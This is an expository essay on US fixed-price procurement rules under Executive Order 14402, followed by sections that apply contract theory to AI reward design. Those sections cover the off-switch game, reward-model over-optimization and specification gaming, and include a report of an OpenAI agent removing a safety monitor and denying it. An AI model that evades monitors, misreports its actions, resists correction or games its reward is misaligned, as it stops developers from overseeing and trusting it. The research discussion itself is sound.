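Commercial crew is probably the best example for defenders of fixed-price contracts, because NASA got a working spacecraft from SpaceX and Boeing bore most of the cost of its own failure. NASA could wait for Boeing because SpaceX was already flying. To have a second supplier, NASA committed up to $4.2 billion to another spacecraft. Neither the A-12 nor the KC-46 program had a second supplier.

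## Procurement rules and the 2026 US fixed-price default

Congress and the White House have changed which type of contract they tell US agencies to prefer several times. In the late 1980s, after expensive trouble with fixed-price development, Congress made it harder for the Defense Department to develop major weapons at a fixed price. Before the department could award a large contract this way, a senior official had to find that the program's risk had fallen far enough to allow realistic pricing.

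By 2009 the worry had shifted to cost-reimbursement contracts, on which spending had grown quickly. President Barack Obama told agencies to prefer fixed prices and to repay costs only when they could not define their needs well enough for a fixed price. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017 required the Defense Department to prefer fixed-price contracts and to obtain special approval for high-value cost-reimbursement contracts, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The department loosened this rule in 2022, after senators acknowledged in a committee report that a fixed price "may not be suitable for all acquisitions".

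### How much a mandate can change

A general preference for fixed prices matters only if agencies would otherwise have chosen another type of contract. Kim and Brown (2017), in *Autonomy Versus Control in Procurement and Contracting*, examined contracts that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services signed in fiscal years 2004 to 2008. For each of 17 products that all three departments buy, they sampled up to 34 contracts from each department.

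The departments behaved similarly, each using fixed prices for about three-quarters of its purchases. They tended to use cost-reimbursement contracts for products that are hard to describe and hard to make, and fixed-price contracts for simple ones. Kim and Brown conclude that departments were already following the existing guidance, so another general rule favoring fixed prices would change little. A government that wants fewer cost-reimbursement contracts would do better to buy fewer of the products that call for them.

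This does not show the departments chose well, since all three could have been repaying costs on the same products out of habit. The data also end before the 2009 drive, so the study predicts the effect of a mandate without observing one. The three-quarters figure gives each product roughly equal weight, however much the government spends on it, so it is not a share of spending.

### Executive Order 14402

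President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), on April 30, 2026. The order makes fixed-price contracts the "default and preferred method of procurement" and treats cost reimbursement as an exception.

The administration mainly argues that a contractor that gets its costs back has little reason to control them, a problem economists call moral hazard. It adds that cost-reimbursement contracts often leave the product or service poorly defined. It also wants predictable budgets and simpler administration. The order cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) puts all federal contract spending that year at over $750 billion, so these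 consulting contracts would be nearly a sixth of the total. The $120 billion figure does not show how much fixed prices would have saved.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* also appeals to business practice, arguing that private buyers frequently set a fixed cost for a well-defined outcome and that federal agencies too often do not. The building records from Northern California give this argument little support, because private buyers there appear to have chosen cost-plus contracts for many complex projects. However, construction may be a poor guide to consulting.

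Under the order, a contracting officer who wants to use anything other than a fixed price must justify the choice in writing to the agency head. The agency head must also approve the choice if the contract is worth more than $100 million at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security or $10 million at any other agency. Agency heads may delegate the approval only to non-career employees, which in practice means political appointees.

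Contracts that respond to an emergency, a major disaster or a military contingency do not need this approval. Neither do contracts for research and development or for developing major systems before production.

The order also applies to existing contracts. Each agency head had 90 days, until July 29, to review the agency's ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to renegotiate them toward fixed prices as far as practicable, with the same exemptions. Twice a year, agencies must report to the White House budget office on the exceptions they have approved.

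### The FAR Council's guidance

The FAR Council maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its June 25 memorandum, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia et al., 2026), gave agencies model text for implementing the order, to be adopted by July 15. An agency adopts the text through a class deviation, which lets it depart from the published regulation until a permanent rule is issued. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many other agencies, issued its own version, as Koses explains in *Support of Executive Order 14402*. When one agency buys for another, the threshold of the agency that needs the work applies.

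The order requires a written justification to the agency head whatever the contract's value, but the memorandum's model text requires one only at or above the thresholds. Below them, the officer still has to explain the choice in the acquisition plan or the contract file.

The memorandum is stricter about level-of-effort contracts, under which the contractor supplies a set amount of work over a set period for a fixed sum. The regulation classes these as fixed-price, but the memorandum now requires a justification for them too, which closes an obvious way around the default. Suppose an agency pays $2 million for 10,000 hours of engineering advice. The contractor loses money if an hour costs it more than $200. But if the problem turns out to need 15,000 hours, the agency has to pay for the other 5,000 or go without a solution. The contract pays for hours of work rather than a solution, so the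 contractor has little reason to finish early.

Fixed-price incentive contracts also count as fixed-price under the regulation, and the order adopts the regulation's definition, but the memorandum leaves some doubt about them. It expressly exempts them from justification when the incentive is "based solely on factors other than cost", such as prompt delivery. It does not mention the ordinary kind, in which the two sides share overruns and savings. This may be because they are already fixed-price, but a cautious officer could read the wording to mean that cost sharing requires approval.

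The doubt matters because, under Laffont and Tirole's theory, a buyer who is unsure of the contractor's costs should share them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Defense Department rules recommend fixed-price incentive contracts for programs whose costs have varied by 3% to 4%. If officers come to believe that sharing overruns requires the agency head's approval, they have a reason to choose a firm fixed price instead, and the contractor will charge for the extra risk.

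The order's definition also includes contracts that "tie profit to performance-based metrics when appropriate", another loose phrase that could describe a cost-plus contract with a performance fee, such as Boeing's for the core stage of NASA's Space Launch System. The memorandum rules out this reading by requiring a justification for cost-reimbursement incentive contracts above the thresholds.

### Where the rules follow the theory

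The regulation permits cost reimbursement only when an agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate the costs accurately enough. How well an agency can define its requirements is close to design completeness, which determines the choice of contract in Bajari and Tadelis's model. The exemptions for research and for developing major systems also cover work that is usually too complex to plan in full.

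Still, these categories are only a rough proxy for complexity. A department replacing a decades-old payroll system may face as many surprises as a weapons laboratory, yet its project may not qualify as research or as a major system. The exemption for major systems also ends when production begins, though much of Boeing's loss on the KC-46 came from production.

The exemptions make it easier to develop an aircraft under cost-plus, but they do nothing to discourage a fixed price. The Navy could sign another fixed-price development contract like the A-12's without asking for an exception. In the late 1980s, Congress instead required officials who wanted a fixed price for risky development to justify it.

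### What the approvals cost

In the earlier worked example, a project is worth 150 to the buyer and costs 100 under a fixed price or 110 under cost-plus. A change reduces the project's value by 40 under the fixed price. If the plans are already written, a fixed price is better when the chance of a change is below 25%. Now suppose that getting cost-plus approved takes staff time and delay worth 2. The agency will then choose a fixed price up to a 30% chance of a change. On a project with a 28% chance, it gains 38.8 instead of the 40 it would gain from cost-plus without the approval requirement. On projects with a chance above 30%, it still chooses cost-plus, but gains 38 instead of 40.

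The default can be worth its approval cost if officers choose cost-plus too readily. A fixed-price project takes careful, tedious specification, and the officer who does that work does not keep the savings. If officers count the tedium as a loss of 5, they will choose cost-plus whenever the chance of a change is above 12.5%. Making cost-plus equally tedious restores the 25% cutoff. The government then gains 44 instead of 40 on a project with a 15% chance of a change, but it bears the approval cost on every project that really needs cost-plus. Whether the default is worthwhile depends on how many officers were choosing badly before, which Kim and Brown's data cannot show.

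The thresholds exempt small contracts from the heaviest paperwork, which would be most burdensome relative to their value. Even so, National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts a greater burden on contracting officers and delays in approval. Many offices are already short of time, and the study of retiring contracting officers found that overworked offices sign fewer firm-fixed-price contracts. Writing justifications leaves officers less time for the planning that would make a fixed price safe.

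The administration has paired the default with courses on fixed-price contracts for contracting staff, according to *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026). This training addresses the right problem if, as Holbrook suggests in *The Fixed Price Push Is Really a Scope Discipline Problem*, the critical issue is discipline about the scope of the work rather than the transfer of risk. Changing only the form of payment leaves the same gaps in the agency's plans and makes them more expensive to fill.

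Agencies can also fix the price of only part of a contract. Under the model text, they should consider this whenever a fixed price does not suit the whole job, and the thresholds then apply only to the part without a fixed price. A civilian agency with a $14 million project could fix the price of $5 million of routine work and repay costs on the remaining $9 million without going to the agency head. This fits the theory well, since the agency can describe the routine work more completely than the rest. The agency still needs auditors to check that the contractor does not shift hours from one part to the other.

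### Renegotiating contracts already under way

The approval rules also apply to existing contracts with at least 18 months left on July 15, 2026, counting any options to extend. Agencies have until July 15, 2027, to justify these contracts.

Converting a cost-reimbursement contract to a fixed price partway through can make sense, because by then the parties know more about the work. The regulation has long advised agencies not to keep repaying costs once experience gives them a basis for a firmer price. The Air Force repaid costs first on the F-117 and moved to a fixed price later.

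But a contractor that sees the conversion coming has a reason to delay cutting costs. Suppose it spends 100 a year under a cost-plus contract and knows how to do the work for 90. If it cuts costs now, the agency keeps the saving and will expect a fixed price near 90. If it waits until the agency has agreed to a price near 100, it keeps about 10 a year. This is the ratchet effect from Laffont and Tirole's theory of repeated contracts, and a public deadline for renegotiation may strengthen it.

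The government also has some bargaining power, because it can decline to exercise an option. If it does exercise one, US law requires it to do so exactly on the contract's terms. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), warns that contractors may have to renegotiate prices under the threat of losing an option. For a contractor that has hired staff for a five-year job, this is hold-up by the buyer. The agency faces a risk too, because letting an option lapse can leave it without anyone who knows the work.

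### Objections from lawyers and analysts

Fox Rothschild objects to giving political appointees the final say over large contracts, which breaks with the practice of earlier administrations. Senior career officials and experts generally make award decisions, partly to keep politics out of them. The order's rationale is that exceptions should carry "senior-level accountability". Appointees answer to an elected president, but they may know less than career officials about whether a fixed price suits a particular project. A company that wants cost-plus terms also has a reason to seek the appointees' favor, because they rule on exceptions.

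Another objection is that fixed prices can cost more. Wiley points out that the preference for them is not new, and that the difficulty has always been knowing when a fixed price is the cheapest way to buy something once the contractor has added its allowance for risk. The order aims to make spending predictable, but an agency can pay too much for that predictability.

Part of that allowance for risk covers costs the contractor cannot control, such as the market price of steel, so paying it brings no extra effort. An economic price adjustment clause can take such risks off the contractor by tying part of the price to wages or materials. If the clause follows a public index instead of the contractor's own bills, the contractor keeps its full incentive to save. Agencies may use such a clause only when the contracting officer determines that it is necessary. Under a fixed-price default, agencies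 could pay more if contracting officers are reluctant to make that determination.

CSIS's *Avoiding Terminations, Single-Offer Competition, and Costly Changes with Fixed-Price Contracts* finds that the existing literature gives contracting officers little empirical basis for choosing between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts, which leaves them little to guide them in applying the default. The paper also describes fixed prices as less likely to succeed when other requirements are uncertain, which agrees with the theory.

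### Developments through December 2026

On September 18, 2026, the FAR Council proposed a permanent version of the regulation's part on contract types, in a rewrite of the whole regulation. The public had until October 19 to comment. The proposal gives no date for a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, though the short comment period suggests the council wants to move quickly. In the meantime, the default applies through the agencies' class deviations.

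Agencies had to send their first reports to the budget office by July 29. The order does not require anyone to publish them, and none appears to have become public by early December. No one has yet published a measure of how the default has affected prices, delays or the mix of contracts.

Researchers may eventually be able to use the thresholds to find out. A $15 million cost-plus contract for routine services needs the agency head's approval at most civilian agencies but not at NASA or Homeland Security, and a $9.9 million contract does not need it at any agency. Researchers could compare contracts just above and just below a threshold, much as the study of publicity rules for defense contracts did. The comparison would fail if agencies shrink or split contracts to stay below the threshold, because the contracts on each side would then differ in other ways.

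## From procurement contracts to AI objectives

A developer who trains an AI agent has to decide in advance what counts as success, much as a buyer does when signing a contract. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer writes a reward function, which scores what the agent does in each situation. The agent learns behavior that earns a high score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions and contracts have the same basic weakness, because nobody can write one that covers every case.

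### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to score well by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such mistakes in specifying rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Rewards have gaps for reasons similar to those that leave gaps in contracts. People cannot think of everything, and writing down what they do think of takes time and money. A court cannot enforce a term that it cannot verify, and a developer cannot train a system toward a goal that no known method can turn into a reward. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties may leave a term open because they expect to know more later, and a developer may start with a rough reward and plan to revise it.

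Human contractors fill many gaps in their contracts without a new agreement. Suppose a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase. A human mover paid by the box would walk around it, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, such as the mover's duty to avoid breaking the vase, implied terms.

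Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will also need a way to work out implied terms. A fixed list of social norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, the vase does not matter if the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need, unless the patients consider it sacred.

The paper also applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory to rewards. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can't easily score how well it accommodates other drivers. The developer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than it could.

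The paper also suggests measuring more of what an agent's decisions affect. When those decisions matter most, economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm" to the agent, so that it bears all the consequences. Similarly, if a system labels photographs on a social network, its developer could reward it for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage as well as for its labels. An offensive label would then lower the system's score. Strong incentives are less dangerous when the measure leaves out less, although these broader measures are still proxies for what people want.

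### What a missing goal can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several things and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force the system to make tradeoffs. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

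Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The system raises the two it is scored on equally and lets the other two fall equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

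Optimization helps at first, because the system trades a little of what is plentiful for a lot of what is scarce. Past a score of 10, further optimization destroys more value than it creates. The last step in the table lowers the true value by almost 2, but a developer who watched only the score would see it rise by about 0.1 and have no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing a fixed, incomplete objective without limit eventually drives the true value to the person below any given level. The person must prefer more of every attribute, and each attribute must use up a shared resource. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if extra amounts of each attribute add less and less value relative to the resources they use. At least one attribute omitted from the objective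 must also be able to fall far enough.

In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem also covers only unlimited optimization, so it does not show how soon the harm begins. But it applies even if the objective omits only one of a hundred attributes.

One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is for the developer to update the objective at each check, so that the system pursues the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those would be revenue and engagement at the start, but diversity and well-being if the system had already reached the fourth row.

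Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement as long as some attributes clearly matter more than others. They assume that the system sacrifices an omitted attribute only to gain on a scored one, changes the world slowly enough between checks, and does not block the updates. Without the first of these assumptions, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The developer must also be able to judge attributes that the current objective omits.

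### Why an uncertain agent would defer

Updating works only if the agent accepts correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows what she wants will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting and not disabling its off switch. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

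People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.8, and it remains the better choice until the error rate reaches one in three. But a robot that is 98% sure the action is good should ignore anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time. The paper assumes instead that people err less often when more is at stake, but the tradeoff is similar. Ignoring people is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

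A robot that is too unsure of its goal is of little use. In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn about the goal from that source, and then decide for itself.

### The comparison item by item

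Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the general theory of incomplete contracts, but they do not discuss the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts that Bajari and Tadelis study. Extending the comparison to that choice takes further steps.

| Procurement | AI agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with gaps | Reward function with gaps | Stated in the literature |
| Fixed price | Fixed objective | Inference |
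| Design completeness | Share of situations that the objective scores correctly | Inference |
| Power of incentives | Optimization pressure | Mostly inference |
| Change order | Revised objective | Stated in the literature |
| Adaptation cost | Resistance to correction | Partly inference |

A fixed objective resembles a fixed price because the developer sets it in advance and it doesn't adjust when circumstances change. Optimization pressure resembles a contract's power because both determine how strongly the agent pursues what the developer or buyer measures. The self-driving car supports part of this comparison, since its developer weakens a reward to protect something unmeasured. But lower optimization pressure usually means training or searching less, which is different from weakening one reward.

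The literature supports the comparison with change orders more directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare planned renegotiation of a contract with planned revisions to an AI agent's reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how such revisions can help.

When an AI system resists correction, the problem resembles hold-up by a contractor. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that developers may have to "buy out" a powerful system by giving it a reason to accept a new objective. They also warn that a system expecting a revision might withhold information to protect its current reward. A contractor that keeps quiet about a flaw in the plans has a similar motive.

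The claim that stronger optimization makes an agent harder to correct is an inference from Bajari and Tadelis's model, in which a fixed price makes changes more expensive. *The Off-Switch Game* links resistance to shutdown with the agent's certainty about its goal, not with how hard the developer has optimized it. Certainty and optimization may go together if heavy training on one score makes an agent act as though that score were the whole goal, but *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't establish this.

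If the comparison holds, developers should optimize hard when an objective covers the job well, and less when the job is complex and later correction would be difficult. This matches the procurement advice to use fixed-price contracts for simple projects and cost-plus contracts for complex ones.

### Where the comparison fails

A developer does not have to pay an AI agent to take part, so the agent earns no information rent and Laffont and Tirole's argument for weak incentives does not apply. Without rent, the best power in the earlier example with two types of contractor would be 1. The agent also charges no risk premium. The only remaining reasons for restraint are therefore costly changes and quality that the objective does not measure.

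Hidden information can still be a problem, because the developer may not know what a trained agent is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for human input could reveal how well its goals match the developer's, since a poorly aligned agent loses more when a human intervenes. Counting its requests would not work, because the agent could ask often about harmless decisions and never about important ones.

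Unlike a contractor, an AI agent may not dislike effort. With less training on a task, it may work just as persistently but less skillfully. A capable contractor that has stopped trying has no obvious AI counterpart, so a developer who wants less optimization may also have to accept less skill.

Developers also partly shape an agent's motives through training, whereas a buyer hires a contractor that already has its own interests and can only change which actions are profitable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore describe the relationship between developer and agent as cooperative in principle, with conflict arising once the system's reward differs from what people want. Developers could remove this conflict, while buyers can only manage theirs. But a badly chosen reward may do more lasting damage than a badly written contract if the agent carries what it has learned into other tasks.

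Correcting an AI system's objective is usually easy today, because a developer can change it and retrain the system without the system's consent. This weakens the case for restraint. In the earlier procurement example, a fixed price saved 10 but each change destroyed 40. If a change destroyed only 5, the fixed price would be better even if a change were certain. By the same reasoning, a developer who can correct mistakes with little loss should optimize hard and revise the objective when needed.

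However, the developer has to notice the mistake first, and revising the objective does not undo harm already done. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Correction may remain easy only when the developer already knows what went wrong.

Optimization can also create the cases that the objective handles badly. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, the chance that the plans fail depends on how complete they are, not on the power of the contract. An earthquake is equally likely under either contract. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system reaches the harmful part of the table because it keeps raising its score. Suppose stronger optimization increases the chance of failure from 10% to 30%. With a loss of 40 per failure, the expected loss rises from 4 to 12, which offsets most of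 the saving of 10. If the chance rose to 40%, the expected loss would increase by 12, and strong optimization would no longer be worthwhile.

Making an AI objective more complete may also protect less than making a contract more complete. A contract that covers 99% of cases is usually a good one, but an objective with a small error can lead to a very bad result if a system optimizes it hard enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the objective slightly rewards a step on the way to the goal. The system earns its highest average score by staying at that step forever, so it never reaches the goal.

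Finally, weaker incentives help only if something else directs the agent well. In the two-task model, the contractor's liking for good work did this. An AI agent under less pressure to raise its score relies more on whatever else it has learned. If its earlier training taught it to avoid breaking vases, training it less hard on the score may preserve that habit; otherwise, the developer gets a less capable agent that still breaks them. Fines and the loss of reputation help to discipline human contractors but are hard to apply to an AI system.

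### Guidance for cases that instructions do not cover

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is partly an attempt to provide this other direction. The October 29, 2026 version has five core values and treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

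*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that describes two opposite mistakes. One is to follow only the literal words, which fails people in cases they did not anticipate, and the other is to be a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces their judgment with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. A model that does this is like a contractor who notices a flaw in the plans and proposes a change order, instead of building the flaw or quietly redesigning the building.

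Under the Spec, models should also support correction and shutdown, and report any disagreement. If they did so reliably, their instructions would remain easy to change.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings for unexpected ones. The Spec combines a few firm rules with many defaults that users and developers can change. For side effects, it lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions proportionate to the task. The model has to weigh these against finishing quickly, which is close to the problem of the robot and the vase.

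The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. If OpenAI rewards a model for appearing to follow the Spec, that reward is itself a proxy for following it and can have gaps. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to show a model what to do in hard cases.

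### Paying for AI by the token or by the result

People also buy AI services, which makes the comparison with procurement literal. Many providers charge a set price per token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one, so the bill depends on how many tokens the provider reports. This resembles a time-and-materials contract. The provider keeps the saving if it produces each token more cheaply, but it has little financial reason to use fewer tokens.

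*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyzes this as a principal–agent problem. A provider can divide the same text into tokens in different ways, and its revenue is proportional to the number it reports, so it has an incentive to report more tokens than the model produced. At $10 per million tokens, for example, reporting 1.2 million tokens instead of 1 million would add $2 to a $10 bill for the same text. This incentive does not prove that any provider overcharges, but it gives customers a reason to want something like the audit rights that the US government has under cost-reimbursement contracts.

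A provider could instead charge by the result, for example for each customer complaint its agent resolves. This is closer to a fixed price, and the provider no longer gains by padding the token count. But the provider then bears the risk that a task turns out to be hard. Suppose the provider spends $6 to produce a million tokens, and an easy task takes one million tokens while a hard one takes five million. At $20 per result, the provider earns $14 on an easy task and loses $10 on a hard one.

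| Task | Provider's cost | Bill at $10 per million tokens | Bill at $20 per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $6 | $10 | $20 |
| Hard | $30 | $50 | $20 |

If customers can tell which tasks are hard and can choose how to pay, they will pay by the result for the hard ones and by the token for the easy ones. This is adverse selection again, but with the buyer holding the hidden information. The provider would have to raise its price per result or check tasks before accepting them.

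Paying by result also requires a definition of success. If a complaint counts as resolved once the customer stops writing, the provider has a reason to make writing back difficult. A software company that pays for each bug fixed may get code that passes its tests but does not fix the underlying problem.

These payment rules give incentives to the provider rather than directly to the AI model, but the provider often trains the model. A provider that charges by the token has less reason to train its model to be brief, although competitors with shorter answers could take its customers. A provider that charges by the result has a reason to train the model on whatever the contract counts as success. If that definition leaves out something the customer needs, the model's objective would leave it out too. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit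 and not for revenue, but customers would find it hard to verify such a promise from their bills.

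## Experiments on optimizing AI systems against a fixed reward

According to the theory of incomplete objectives, optimizing a proxy helps up to a point and then does harm. Since 2022, researchers have looked for that point in chatbots, coding agents and simulated worlds. Many have found it, but in some experiments more training did no further damage. The results depend largely on how the reward is flawed.

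### Reward models and the over-optimization curve

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so developers often train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its score serves as the proxy objective. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

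Researchers usually measure how far this optimization has gone by the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot and the original one. For each answer the optimized chatbot gives, they take the natural logarithm of how many times as likely that answer has become, then average over its answers. If every answer it gives is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

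Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized chatbots against the small models and scored the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted it were

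best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means that over-optimization sets in sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

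| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers. Selection alone would need an impractically large number of answers to undo that gain completely, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point because each training step builds on the last.

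Random errors in the reward model would not necessarily produce a peak. Suppose the score equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true value on average, so the true value keeps rising with the score. Since the gold score did fall, the small models must have made worse errors than this, giving some poor answers very high scores.

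Larger reward models and more data made the problem less severe. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm itself, so each tenfold increase in data raises it by only about 2.3. More data justifies stronger optimization, much as better plans justify a fixed price, but the returns diminish quickly. The experiments used methods that select or reweight existing answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

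Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n.

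### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found the pattern less often in small, randomly generated simulated worlds. The study paired true rewards with proxies of varying accuracy, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

Their explanation is geometric. An agent can spend only so much time in each place, so the set of its possible behaviors has boundaries. At first, training can move the agent's behavior straight in the direction that the proxy favors, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards are reasonably similar. Once the behavior reaches a boundary, training has to move it along that boundary, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

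Karwowski and colleagues describe the difference between two rewards as an angle, which is zero if they rank all behavior in the same order. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. For an angle of 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when this gain falls below half its maximum.

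This rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top 10%, for example, rather than looking for the single best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her guarantee that the expected harm is then at most ten times that of picking from the whole distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

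The guarantee holds because choosing from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is when people choose. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in 10,000 tries, and it does damage of 1,000. Their expected damage is 0.1 per try, so the quantilizer's is at most 1. If the disastrous action scored highest, a maximizer would take it every time and do damage of 1,000 per try.

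A tenfold limit is reassuring only if the ordinary distribution is already very safe. The limit also compounds over repeated choices, so after ten choices a harmful sequence could be up to 10 billion times as likely as under the ordinary distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action. In Carey's experiments with three simulated tasks, quantilizers outperformed agents that maximized the proxy. But imitating the human demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks. One of these was the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

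### Penalties for leaving trusted behavior

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when a chatbot drifts from its starting point, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

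In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a reason for such penalties and suggest a better penalty. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under some trusted behavior, such as ordinary human driving. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. An agent that maximizes average speed breaks this correlation by blocking the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

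If r is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations under the trusted behavior, their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

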